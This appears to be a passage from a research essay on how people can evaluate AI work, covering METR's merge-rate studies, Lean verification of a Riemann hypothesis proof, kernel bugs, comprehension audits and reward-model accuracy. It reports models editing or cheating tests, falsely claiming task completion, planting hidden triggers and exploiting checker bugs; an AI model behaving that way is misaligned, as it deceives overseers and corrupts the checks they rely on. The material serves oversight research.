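An omission is easier to miss when something similar is present. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) studied how coding agents, AI systems that write and change software on their own, fix slow programs. The agents changed tests in more than a third of their fixes, but only one fix in nine included a performance test. In most fixes, the tests that projects accepted also passed on the unfixed code, so they couldn't show that the fix had worked. A reviewer who sees new tests might assume that someone has measured the speed.

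Evaluation is harder still when nobody can list what a complete answer would contain. Suppose a city asks an AI system for a plan to evacuate a district before a flood. The plan covers the roads, shelters and hospitals, but not the prison. Anyone could confirm the omission once it was pointed out, but someone first has to think of checking for the prison.

One remedy is for an assistant to write its own plan without seeing the policy's, and then compare the two. Two assistants working separately can also roughly estimate how much they have both missed, using a method ecologists use to count animals. If one lists 20 things the plan needs, the other lists 15, and 12 are on both lists, the second assistant has found 60% of the first one's items. If it finds 60% of everything, the complete list has 15 / 0.6 = 25 items, and the two assistants have found 23 of them.

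This estimate assumes that the assistants miss things independently. Two copies of the same model would probably write similar lists, so the estimated number of omissions would be very low even if both had left out the prison.

To measure how well assisted evaluators spot omissions, researchers could delete something from a complete piece of work, much as they plant bugs in code. This wouldn't test whether evaluators notice the absence of something nobody thought to include.

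### Faults spread across a whole work

McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT mostly on short pieces of code, and it couldn't look through several files. They note that real bugs can be spread over many lines and may be hard to locate or explain, but they didn't study such bugs.

Some faults that involve more than one part of a system can still be explained briefly. If one part of a booking system saves bookings in London time and another reads them as New York time, each part may look fine on its own. An assistant that has read both can quote one line from each, and a reviewer can confirm the mismatch in a minute.

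Overall quality is harder to capture in a few quotations. A 300-page report may be repetitive, badly organised and slanted in its choice of examples, even if every paragraph is accurate. An assistant could list hundreds of small faults, but the evaluator would still have to decide how much they matter together. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, but also more likely to include trivial complaints and bugs that didn't exist.

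Sometimes the assistant can show that a work is poor by producing a better one. If a program is needlessly long, for example, the assistant can write one a third as long. The reviewer then has to check that the two programs do the same job, which may be easier than judging whether the original is too long.

### Code that passes tests and code fit to merge

Software provides some numbers on the difference between work that functions and work that people want to keep. When someone proposes a change to a shared project, its maintainers decide whether to merge it into the main code. Tests can check what the code does, but maintainers also care whether other people can understand and extend it.

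METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gave an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. As its *Research Update* (2025) describes, the agent's code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of the proposed changes by hand and judged that none were fit to merge. Each had at least three of these five kinds of fault:

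| Fault | Changes that failed the tests (11) | Changes that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting and similar problems | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of quality | 64% | 50% |

Apart from faults in the core function, changes that passed the tests had about as many faults as those that failed, although four changes are too few to be sure. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix the ones that passed, about a third of the 1.3 hours that maintainers had originally spent on the tasks on average.

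Many of these faults were omissions that a checklist would catch, and METR notes that telling the agent it forgot the documentation might fix that omission. The projects also had unusually high standards, and the reviewers weren't their maintainers.

METR addressed the last point in a larger study, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 real problems from software projects, with tests. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 changes by five AI models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore scored the models relative to that figure, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%.

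Even after this adjustment, maintainers wouldn't have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower in maintainers' reviews than on the tests.

This gap may also be growing. The models' scores from maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than their test scores. But METR considers this weak evidence, and the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR counted only models that were the best available at their release.

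Some changes were rejected for reasons other than overall quality, such as not solving the problem or breaking other code, which a critique could point out. The agents also had only one attempt, while human programmers usually revise their work after a review. The test scores may also be too high. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the benchmark as increasingly contaminated, meaning that models may have seen its problems or solutions in training.

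The maintainers' verdicts aren't ground truth either, since they rejected almost a third of the human changes. In everyday work, maintainers may also be too lenient. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) examined changes in which AI systems reorganised existing code. Projects merged 73.5% of them, including many that triggered new warnings from an automatic quality checker and some that triggered security warnings nobody had visibly discussed.

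### Whether an assistant can judge the whole

A critique can address a whole document, not just a single passage. An assistant can object that a plan has no fallback, that a summary buries its main point, or that a forecast ignores how similar predictions turned out. METR suggests that the gap it found is less likely to be a fundamental barrier if AI judges can give useful feedback on qualities that tests don't measure.

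The coverage critiques in Saunders and colleagues' experiment support this for summaries. McAleese and colleagues also tried CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a first reviewer had rated flawless, most of which weren't code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, people reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, they agreed that it had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second reviewer rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% received similarly poor ratings. The comparison somewhat favours the critic, because the 24% covers only answers in which it claimed to have found a problem. Still, the result shows that a critic trained on code can find serious faults in other kinds of work.

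FrontierCode, Cognition's test for coding agents, is the most direct attempt to judge whole changes to software. As Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 maintainers listed what they would require before merging a solution to each task. Programs check some of the requirements, and an AI model judges others, such as whether the code is readable and follows the project's conventions. To test the grading, the maintainers tried to get a passing score with deliberately bad solutions. They also wrote four solutions of different quality for each task to see whether the scores reflected the differences.

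This is good evidence that an AI judge can apply people's standards to a whole piece of work. But the maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, partly on writing those standards down. For the evacuation plan, that would mean giving the judge a list that already included the prison. FrontierCode doesn't show how well an AI judge does when nobody has written such a list.

There is less evidence about long plans and forecasts. An assistant can easily point out that a forecast's probabilities add up to 130%, but confirming that the whole forecast is too optimistic is much harder. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing AI systems on research projects that finished after the systems' training data ends, so that the experimenters know how each project turned out but the training data doesn't include the results. The same approach could test critiques of forecasts.

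### Combining evidence that shares an assumption

An evaluator may also have to combine many pieces of work into one verdict, which can be wrong even if each piece is sound. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, imagine ten research papers, each giving evidence that a new AI system isn't secretly pursuing goals of its own. Together the papers make a strong case if they are independent, but the case may be much weaker if all ten rely on the same theory of how AI models behave.

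Suppose a safe system would pass each study with probability 0.9 and an unsafe one with probability 0.3. Each pass then favours "safe" by three to one. If the studies are independent, ten passes favour "safe" by 3^10 to one, or about 59,000 to one.

Now suppose the studies share an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and that if it is false, even an unsafe system passes each study with probability 0.9. The probability of ten passes is then

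for a safe system: 0.9^10 ≈ 0.349

for an unsafe system: 0.9 × 0.3^10 + 0.1 × 0.9^10 ≈ 0.035.

The odds are now only about ten to one. Someone who started out thinking that the system was equally likely to be safe or unsafe should put the chance that it is unsafe at about 1 in 11, instead of 1 in 59,000. More studies of the same kind hardly help:

| Studies passed | Odds of "safe" if independent | Odds of "safe" with the shared assumption |
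|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 |
| 3 | 27 to 1 | 7.5 to 1 |
| 5 | 243 to 1 | 9.6 to 1 |
| 10 | 59,000 to 1 | 10 to 1 |

The odds can never exceed ten to one, however many of these studies the system passes. A single study of the same strength that didn't depend on the assumption would raise them to 30 to one. Testing the assumption could help more. If that reduced the chance that the assumption is false to 1%, the odds would rise to about 100 to one.

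An assistant that reviews one paper at a time may find nothing wrong with any of them. An assistant that reads all ten could point out the shared assumption, and the evaluator could confirm that the papers share it by checking a passage in each. But the evaluator can't look up how likely the assumption is to be false, and the result depends almost entirely on that number. If the chance were 30% instead of 10%, the odds would be about three to one, the same as for a single sound study.

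Other links between papers are harder to find. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-written research to have more of them, because the systems that write it share weights and training data. They add that papers can be dependent as a group even when every pair is independent. For example, when two fair coins are tossed, any two of these facts are independent, but together they determine the third: whether the first coin lands heads, whether the second does, and whether the two match.

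Bowkis and colleagues don't think existing forms of debate and similar methods handle this well, because most of them assume people can easily put the parts of an argument back together. Prover–estimator debate goes further than most, since the estimator has to state how subclaims depend on one another.

Evaluators could also base the verdict on fewer papers, but then they have to trust whoever chose them. Bowkis and colleagues also propose having an AI agent carry out a few new studies designed to capture what a large body of research has found. A second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone, and its success would measure how much those studies had captured. People could then check a few studies more carefully.

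### Harm that appears after the verdict

Some work is satisfactory when the evaluator judges it but causes trouble later. In one FrontierCode task, the agent had to write a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines directly to the error output. This works today because the function prints to the same place. But if someone later changes the function to save warnings in a file, only the first line of this warning will be saved there.

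Advice can also do harm that only shows up later. A programmer who uses AI to learn a new software library may well rate the help highly once the code runs, before they can know how it affected their learning. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) describes randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which AI use left such programmers with a poorer understanding of the library and made them worse at reading and debugging code. On average, it didn't save them significant time either.

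A critique of either example has to predict what will happen. The evaluator can accept the prediction if people have enough experience of similar cases. People can also turn some predictions into rules. In the warning task, a solution passed only if it used the new function for the whole of a long warning, which a reviewer can check without waiting for a later change to cause trouble. Such rules are harder to write for a new kind of system, because nobody has yet spent years maintaining one. AI assistants may not be much help yet, since Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) lists anticipating the long-term consequences of changes among the things coding models still struggle with.

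Evaluators could instead wait to see the consequences, but if the harm takes five years to appear, the feedback will describe a policy that developers replaced long ago. The outcome may also be hard to interpret. Researchers have started to track whether AI-written code survives after projects merge it, and *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) argues that the answer depends on how they measure survival. Code that nobody has changed for a year may be good, or it may be so confusing that nobody is willing to change it.

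Waiting also works only if the harm is small enough to recover from. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the aether, a substance that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed light travelled through. Physicists gave up the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. Later work could correct that mistake, but an overly optimistic safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous AI system before anyone discovers the error.

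### When there is too much work to follow

These problems get worse as the amount of AI-written work grows. Checking a sample works for separate summaries, but if a model makes a thousand changes to one program, the changes affect one another, and reviewers who read only a few may not understand the program as a whole.

Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts can't understand. They report that AI writes at least 75% of new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They also found that the amount of code in leading open-source AI projects had grown while people wrote fewer review comments per line. They quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who admits to barely looking at raw code any more. A colleague says there is no choice but to ask a second copy of a model to read what the first has written. People who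 work this way won't learn about anything the second copy leaves out.

Their proposal, published in October 2026, is to test whether people still understand the work for which they are responsible. A comprehension audit would go like this:

1. Independent auditors choose a piece of research or development, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained.
2. The people responsible explain it in a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes, much like the oral defence of a thesis. They can use AI to find and display material but not to answer questions.
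3. The auditors grade the team's understanding as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. For every important aspect, at least one person must be able to answer.
4. After a failure, the company pauses work on that piece and any release that depends on it until the team has made up the gap. Repeated failures can cost a department its permission to release anything.

The team needs a thorough understanding of the design, the code and the decisions behind them, but it doesn't have to explain why a model behaves as it does beyond what the industry as a whole understands.

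Auditors would examine only a small share of the work. If a fraction f of all projects would fail an audit, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − f)^n. A 99% chance of finding one takes 17 audits when a quarter of projects would fail, and 90 when one in twenty would. So random audits can reveal that a company is generally losing track of its work, but they could easily miss the most important project. Bodkin and colleagues therefore want auditors to choose some projects because they are important or show signs of too little human review.

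Like rejecting work without acceptable evidence, a requirement like this slows the company down, because it can move only as fast as people can understand what it is building. And understanding a piece of work doesn't make it correct. A team that relied on the same false assumption as the ten safety papers could explain every one of them and meet the requirement.

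## Judging outputs by proofs, tests and experiments

People can sometimes confirm that work is correct without understanding how it was produced. They can check it with arithmetic, a proof checker or a set of tests, or compare it with later events. These checks don't depend on following the reasoning behind the work, so an evaluator who has one can judge a far more capable AI system.

### Answers that anyone can confirm

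RSA-896 is a 270-digit challenge number, the product of two large primes. Weis found the primes in September 2026 with help from Claude and gives them in *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026). The search took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, or as much computing as one graphics processor could do in 30 years, according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026). Checking the answer takes one multiplication, which a computer finishes in a fraction of a second. A person can check the last three digits by hand. The primes end in 919 and 489, and 919 × 489 is 449,391, which ends in 391, as RSA-896 does.

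Multiplying the proposed factors checks them equally well whether Claude found them by a standard method, a lucky guess or an idea that no person could follow. The check also remains reliable under optimisation pressure. A policy rewarded only for factors of RSA-896 can't earn that reward with wrong ones, because their product isn't RSA-896. But the check has to exclude the trivial factors, 1 and RSA-896 itself, which also multiply to RSA-896.

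The check also verifies only the answer, not how it was found. Earlier that month, a researcher had factored a smaller challenge number, RSA-260, and credited "good old pencil and paper" in a viral post. In *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?*, Hall asked whether that was true, which multiplying the factors can't show.

Few answers are this easy to confirm. A mathematical proof is nearly as easy if its author writes it in a language that a computer can check.

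### Checking a proof that nobody has read

Lean is the most popular such language among mathematicians. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes how AI has recently made it practical for them to check their own papers with it. A Lean proof has to spell out every step. If one part proves A and another proves that A implies B, a later part can combine them to prove B. A fairly small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if each step follows Lean's rules. The kernel needs no knowledge of the subject, and a persuasive style doesn't affect the result.

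On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge had used Claude to find the proof. It has 17 million lines, so reading it at one line a second without a break would take more than six months. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alpöge released no written version because the drafts ran to more than 250,000 pages.

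The people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day. In the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they list four conditions that it meets:

1. The statement is right. Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted Mathlib's definition of the hypothesis.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it without errors and obtained the same proof file.
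3. The code proves that statement. An author could define "Riemann hypothesis" to mean something trivial and prove that instead, so two independent programs compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's definition.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's kernel and several other checkers accepted it.

A proof could also assume what it is supposed to prove. Lean can list every axiom, or basic assumption, on which a theorem depends, and a gap in the proof shows up as an extra axiom. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports only Lean's three standard axioms for that proof. The first treats two statements as equal if each implies the other. The second lets a proof pick an element from any nonempty collection, and the third lets it treat related objects, such as the fractions 1/2 and 2/4, as the same object.

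The statement is what a person still has to read. In ordinary notation, Mathlib's definition comes to this:

for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1 and s is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2.

Here ζ is the Riemann zeta function, which Mathlib also defines. Loeffler and Stoll had published a formal statement of the hypothesis more than a year earlier, in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), so Alpöge and Claude couldn't choose a version that was easier to prove.

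On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter than the original. It proves the same five theorems, the Riemann hypothesis and four related results. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that six kernels accepted the new version. The statements that a person has to read are identical in both versions. This is a great advantage for oversight, because the amount a person has to read doesn't grow with the length of the proof.

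Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Both published the files or scripts needed to repeat the checks, so readers don't have to rely on Claude's report of the results.

Mathematicians could be confident that the hypothesis was true well before they understood why, because the checks don't explain the proof. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with the help of three AI models, but it still reduces the central step to thirteen assumptions that it doesn't prove.

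A proof written for people was harder to verify. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of a generalised form of the hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Torres notes that the mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to identify problems in it. This is encouraging for AI critiques, but a critic finding no errors in a 940-page proof gives much weaker assurance than a kernel accepting it.

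### How far to trust the checker

Kernels are programs and can have bugs. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a false, AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which Lean's kernel accepted because it was missing a check. The conjecture says that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd.

Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, and colleagues pushed a fix for the kernel bug within an hour of receiving a report. An independent checker, nanoda, had also accepted the "disproof". *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (De Moura, 2026) explains that this was a week-old version of nanoda with an unrelated bug that its developers had since fixed. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its author had modelled that part on the kernel's code. Checkers can therefore miss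 the same errors, much as AI models do.

The computer scientist Lawrence Paulson doubts that extra checkers are worthwhile. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Machine Logic, 2026), he writes that he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught a false proof that a kernel had accepted. Two days later, de Moura reported that a specialised AI system at OpenAI had found further mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda had caught all of them. Nobody had published a false proof that used those mistakes, but the result shows that a second checker can catch what the kernel misses.

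AI makes such bugs more of a concern. A policy trained with a reward for every proof that a checker accepts can earn reward for false theorems if it finds a bug. Breitner (2026) says in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, but that no AI agent Breitner has seen tried to exploit one in Lean unless asked to.

Developers have responded by proving that the checkers are correct. Under Joachim Breitner's supervision, Claude wrote a new checker, con-leche, along with a proof that it never accepts a contradiction. According to De Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), the proof assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent, and a bug in Lean's compiler could still make the program go wrong. Breitner therefore had AI translate con-leche into the programming language Rust, whose compiler is very unlikely to have the same bug, and used a separate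 tool to prove that the translation follows the same method. Con-leche isn't completely independent of Lean's official kernel, because that kernel checked con-leche's proof.

The software around a kernel can mislead people too. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) shows a nonsensical few-line "proof" with Lean's check marks beside it. The cause was a bug in how Lean handles text, not in the kernel's logic. For the Riemann hypothesis, the Lean and Mathlib communities ran the checkers on an exported copy of the proof so that any malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere.

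Size may also become a problem. Con-leche checked the 17-million-line proof in just over three minutes on 64 processor threads. But de Moura mentions one Lean project of more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion, and says the current way of using outside checkers doesn't scale that far.

### Proving the wrong statement

No checker can verify that a formal statement means what its author intended. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a version stated for "natural numbers" looks right and compiles but is false. *Maestro* (2026), which presents a proving system, reports a similar slip in a benchmark of competition problems, where a missing pair of brackets changed the question.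 The third case in the table comes from a collection of AI-generated results that OpenAI released in October 2026.

| Intended statement | What the Lean code stated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | The same equation, but allowing zeros | False, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³ |
| f(1/2) is irrational | f(1)/2 is irrational | False, because Lean gives f(1) the value 0 here |
| Lech's conjecture in algebra, unsolved since 1960 | A corollary from the same paper | True, but not the main result |

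The first two mistakes make the statement false, so a sound checker will reject every attempt to prove it. The third is more dangerous because a statement that is weaker than intended may be true and have a valid proof. Among the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, Buzzard counted about 38 such cases (13%), where the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did, but a reader who saw that a paper had checked code could easily assume so.

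Reading the statement can also be a lot of work. The Riemann hypothesis takes a few lines because Mathlib already had the definitions it needs. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture needs more than 10,000 lines of new definitions and supporting code. The essential definitions for the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom has proved in Lean, take about 5,600 lines of AI-written code. Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked all of them carefully.

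Buzzard thinks the best evidence that Axiom's statement is right is that Axiom could prove it. This is reasonable, since a random mistake in a long list of groups would probably make the theorem false. But a proof is less reassuring if the mistake made the theorem easier to prove, for example by leaving some groups out of the definition of "simple". Training a policy to produce proofs would reward mistakes of that kind. And if policies start using their own concepts, people will have more definitions to read. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), written by Lean experts, warns that formalising everything as fast as possible could do lasting damage.

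Even when the statement is right, the formal proof may not match the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot this argument to translate into Lean:

x³ − x² − x + 1 = (x − 1)(x + 1)², so it is never negative when x ≥ −1.

The factorisation is wrong, since at x = 0 the left side is 1 and the right side is −1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1), and the conclusion does follow from it. The chatbot returned a valid Lean proof of the theorem using the correct factorisation, but the argument the user had written was still wrong.

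Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One written estimate needs bounds on four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version needs five. The Lean proof still establishes the main theorem, and Bastounis and colleagues don't say the written proof is wrong. But an evaluator who wants to reward a correct explanation can't rely on the Lean check alone.

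### Proofs and tests for software

The same method works for programs. A specification states formally what a program should do, and a proof shows that the program does it for every possible input. Such proofs used to take a prohibitive amount of work. According to Langley's *We have proof automation now* (2026), the engineers who proved seL4, a small operating-system core, correct spent about ten times as long on the proof as on designing and writing the code. Langley argues that AI can take over most of this work, because it hardly matters what the proof looks like once the statement being proved is correct.

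People find it hard to write down everything they want. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. Those two conditions are enough for sorting, but nobody has a complete list of conditions for a good tax program or a pleasant website.

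Developers therefore rely mostly on tests, which run the program on particular inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. In Leangineering's *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (2026), a programmer rebuilds a well-known sample website and defines success as passing the project's official tests, but considers the result only "somewhat" ready for real use.

Passing many tests is good evidence that a program handles similar inputs correctly. In *I checked Clojure's core with Lean and differential testing*, Yamashita (2026) compared data structures in the programming language Clojure with their Java equivalents. One component gave matching results in 3 million operations, enough for a 95% chance of revealing an error that affects one random operation in a million. But Yamashita found 17 apparently unreported bugs in separate code nearby, having expected to find none in data structures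 that many people had used for years.

Random tests are also very unlikely to find a rare trigger. If a program misbehaves only when it receives one particular 64-bit number, the chance that 3 million random inputs include that number is about one in six trillion. If a policy planted such a trigger, its program would almost certainly pass the tests.

A sound proof checker accepts a false theorem only if it has a bug, but a test suite can accept a wrong program even when the suite works as intended. A model can pass by recognising the test inputs and returning the expected answers, or by editing the tests. Researchers measure this tendency to cheat by giving models tasks that have no honest solution. For example, if one test requires a function to return 4 for some input and another requires 5 for the same input, a model can pass both only by cheating.

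Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own figures for impossible coding tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported having completed the task in 29% of samples. These figures measure different behaviour, so they don't show which model was more honest. They are also weak evidence of how often the models cheated on ordinary tasks that can be completed. Both companies have since released newer models. But Bowkis and colleagues say that such behaviour appears to get worse as tasks get harder, which is a bad sign for evaluators who hope to use tests on work beyond their own ability.

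Developers can prevent the crudest forms of cheating by running the tests on a copy that the policy can't change, keeping some tests secret, and checking a claim of success by running the program. These precautions don't help with faults that no test measures, such as those that led maintainers to reject about half of the passing changes in METR's study. Secret tests can also lose their value during training, because training favours mistakes that those tests miss.

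### Waiting for the outcome

People can check some predictions against later events. If a forecaster predicts where a hurricane will be in three days, anyone can measure the error three days later. People can therefore compare an AI system with human forecasters on the same storms without knowing any meteorology or how the system works.

They can also score predictions that give a probability. One common method is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If a storm has a true probability q of reaching the coast, the expected score is

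q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term doesn't depend on the forecast, and the first is smallest when p equals q, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability as accurately as possible. Training on such scores pushes a policy towards accuracy, and there is no person for it to persuade.

This works for hurricanes because the outcome is known quickly, there are many storms to learn from, and a forecast doesn't change where the storm goes. A test forecast also does no harm if people don't act on it. Most important decisions lack at least one of these advantages.

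Drug trials, for example, are usually too short to reveal liver damage that appears after fifteen years. They can also miss harm that is immediate but rare. If a drug harms one patient in 1,000, a trial of 3,000 people has a 95% chance of including at least one case. If it harms one in 100,000, the chance is 3%. Even if a case appears, doctors may not be able to tell that the drug caused it.

Training a model on trial results could make slow harms more common. If delaying harm were easier than preventing it, a model rewarded when its drugs look safe after two years would learn to design drugs whose harms appear later.

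When the real outcome takes too long to observe, people use an early sign of it, such as a blood test for liver damage. In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike accepts that a model can learn to exploit any such stand-in if trained on it for long enough, but argues that a stand-in can be useful for a while before it needs replacing. Someone must then notice when it has stopped working, which is difficult if the real outcome is still years away.

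Bowkis and colleagues point out that repeated testing has corrected many mistakes in fields such as physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, but has worked less well in psychology, where testing them is harder. Some work is too dangerous to test this way, including safety research on powerful AI and plans for running a power grid. Engineers can try a grid plan in a simulation or on a small network, but someone must then judge whether the real grid would behave the same way.

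### Whether assistants can help choose the check

With external checks, people don't have to follow the policy's reasoning, but they do have to decide which statement to prove, which tests to run or which outcomes to measure. AI assistants can help with these decisions if they point out mistakes that people can confirm.

Some already do. The system in *Maestro* found 22 false statements across several Lean benchmarks, including the one with the missing brackets, and proved in Lean that each was false. Most were mistakes in translating the mathematics, though one was already wrong in the original paper. The maintainers of one benchmark later removed the two statements the system had refuted in it. These critiques are about as easy to verify as critiques can be, since Lean confirms that the statement is false and a person only has to see why it differs from the intended one.

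An assistant can also compare a formal proof with a written one. Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra Ultra about the estimate that worried them in the Navier–Stokes proof. In under four minutes, it reported that the estimate needed four extra derivatives in the paper but five in the Lean code, and it gave the page and line numbers. The same model had corrected the wrong factorisation without mentioning it when it had to produce a working proof. This suggests that developers should ask a model directly about mismatches rather than expect it to mention them while translating. However, they had already told the model which estimate to examine, so the example doesn't show that it would have found the problem when checking the whole paper.

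Other results are less encouraging. *AI4SLT* (2026) describes an AI-assisted project to formalise part of statistics, in which three false statements survived several rounds of review by the AI. When the agent couldn't prove them, it kept proposing bigger changes to the proof. A person eventually discovered that the statements were false by building counterexamples. *AI4SLT* recommends that people read every statement before anyone tries to prove it, and suspect the statement when a proof keeps failing. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) uses a more structured AI review, which has a separate prompt for each type of error and lets the model mark doubtful cases for further review.

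Failed proofs give a warning only when a statement is false. To find a statement that is too weak, an assistant could look for an obviously bad solution that satisfies it. For the sorting program, it would only have to point out that an empty list passes. It could check a test suite similarly through mutation testing, which means making small deliberate errors in a working program and counting how many the tests catch. If the tests miss 30 of 100 errors, a person can look at those 30 to see what the tests leave out.

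This is harder for experiments. An assistant helping to evaluate a drug might warn that similar drugs have damaged the liver after ten years and suggest a blood test that could give an earlier sign. People could confirm what happened with the other drugs, but they would still have to judge whether the blood test predicts damage from this one.

An assistant built from the policy may also misunderstand a request in the same way the policy does. Suppose a hospital asks for software that prioritizes the most urgent patients, and the policy takes "urgent" to mean those who have waited longest. If a copy of the policy writes the specification and the tests, the program will satisfy the specification and pass every test, and the sickest patients will still have to wait. A nurse could reveal the mistake by listing five imaginary patients in the order they should be seen, before looking at anything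 the AI has produced.

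## Full verdicts on quality compared with catching only the worst failures

People evaluate AI outputs for two purposes. One is to train a policy to do better work, which requires telling better outputs from worse across the whole range of quality. The other is to prevent disasters, which only requires catching the few outputs that would do serious harm.

An evaluator can be good at ranking outputs by quality but bad at catching the worst failures, or the reverse. Suppose one of 10,000 outputs is disastrous, and an evaluator ranks all the others perfectly but rates the disastrous one best. It still picks the better output in 99.98% of all possible pairs, because only 0.02% of the pairs include the disastrous one. A second evaluator always spots the disastrous output but can't tell the others apart, so it picks correctly only about half the time. A test of ranking would strongly favor the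 first evaluator, even though only the second would prevent the disaster.

### What average scores hide

Researchers usually test a reward model by how often it ranks two outputs correctly. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that this measure counts every wrong ranking as equally harmful, although some do no damage in training. It cites evidence that ranking accuracy is often a poor guide to how well a model performs after training.

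The number of errors can also change much less than their size. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) compares a standard reward model with one trained on finer-grained preferences. The second model made 35% fewer errors (282 instead of 433), and when it did prefer the wrong answer, the average margin was 87% smaller. Part of that drop may only reflect the second model's narrower range of scores.

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng et al., 2026) tested 27 AI judges on 1,019 recordings of AI agents using computers, which people had labelled as successes or failures. The leading judges did adequately on the full set. On 284 hard cases, mostly ones that had divided the human labellers, the best judge was right less than 70% of the time and the average judge 52%, which is close to chance. The judges were weakest at catching failures, accepting failed runs far more often than they rejected successful ones, typically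 when the agent said it had finished.

Detectors built to catch one kind of failure can be uneven too. *RH-Detect* (2026) tested how well AI models recognise reward hacking. When shown pairs of one bad and one good output, the best model gave the bad one a higher suspicion score about 96% of the time. The four stronger models were right in 98–100% of cases where a policy had tampered with its reward, but did worst where the policy had exploited its environment. There were at most 43 examples of environment exploitation, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

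### Low stakes and high stakes

A few missed failures matter more when a single output can do more damage. Paul Christiano calls a setting low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of the system's decisions, and only its average behaviour over a long period matters. If a chatbot starts giving bad recipes, its developers can collect complaints and retrain it before much harm is done. In a high-stakes setting, a single decision, such as deleting a hospital's only copy of its records, can do harm that retraining can't undo.

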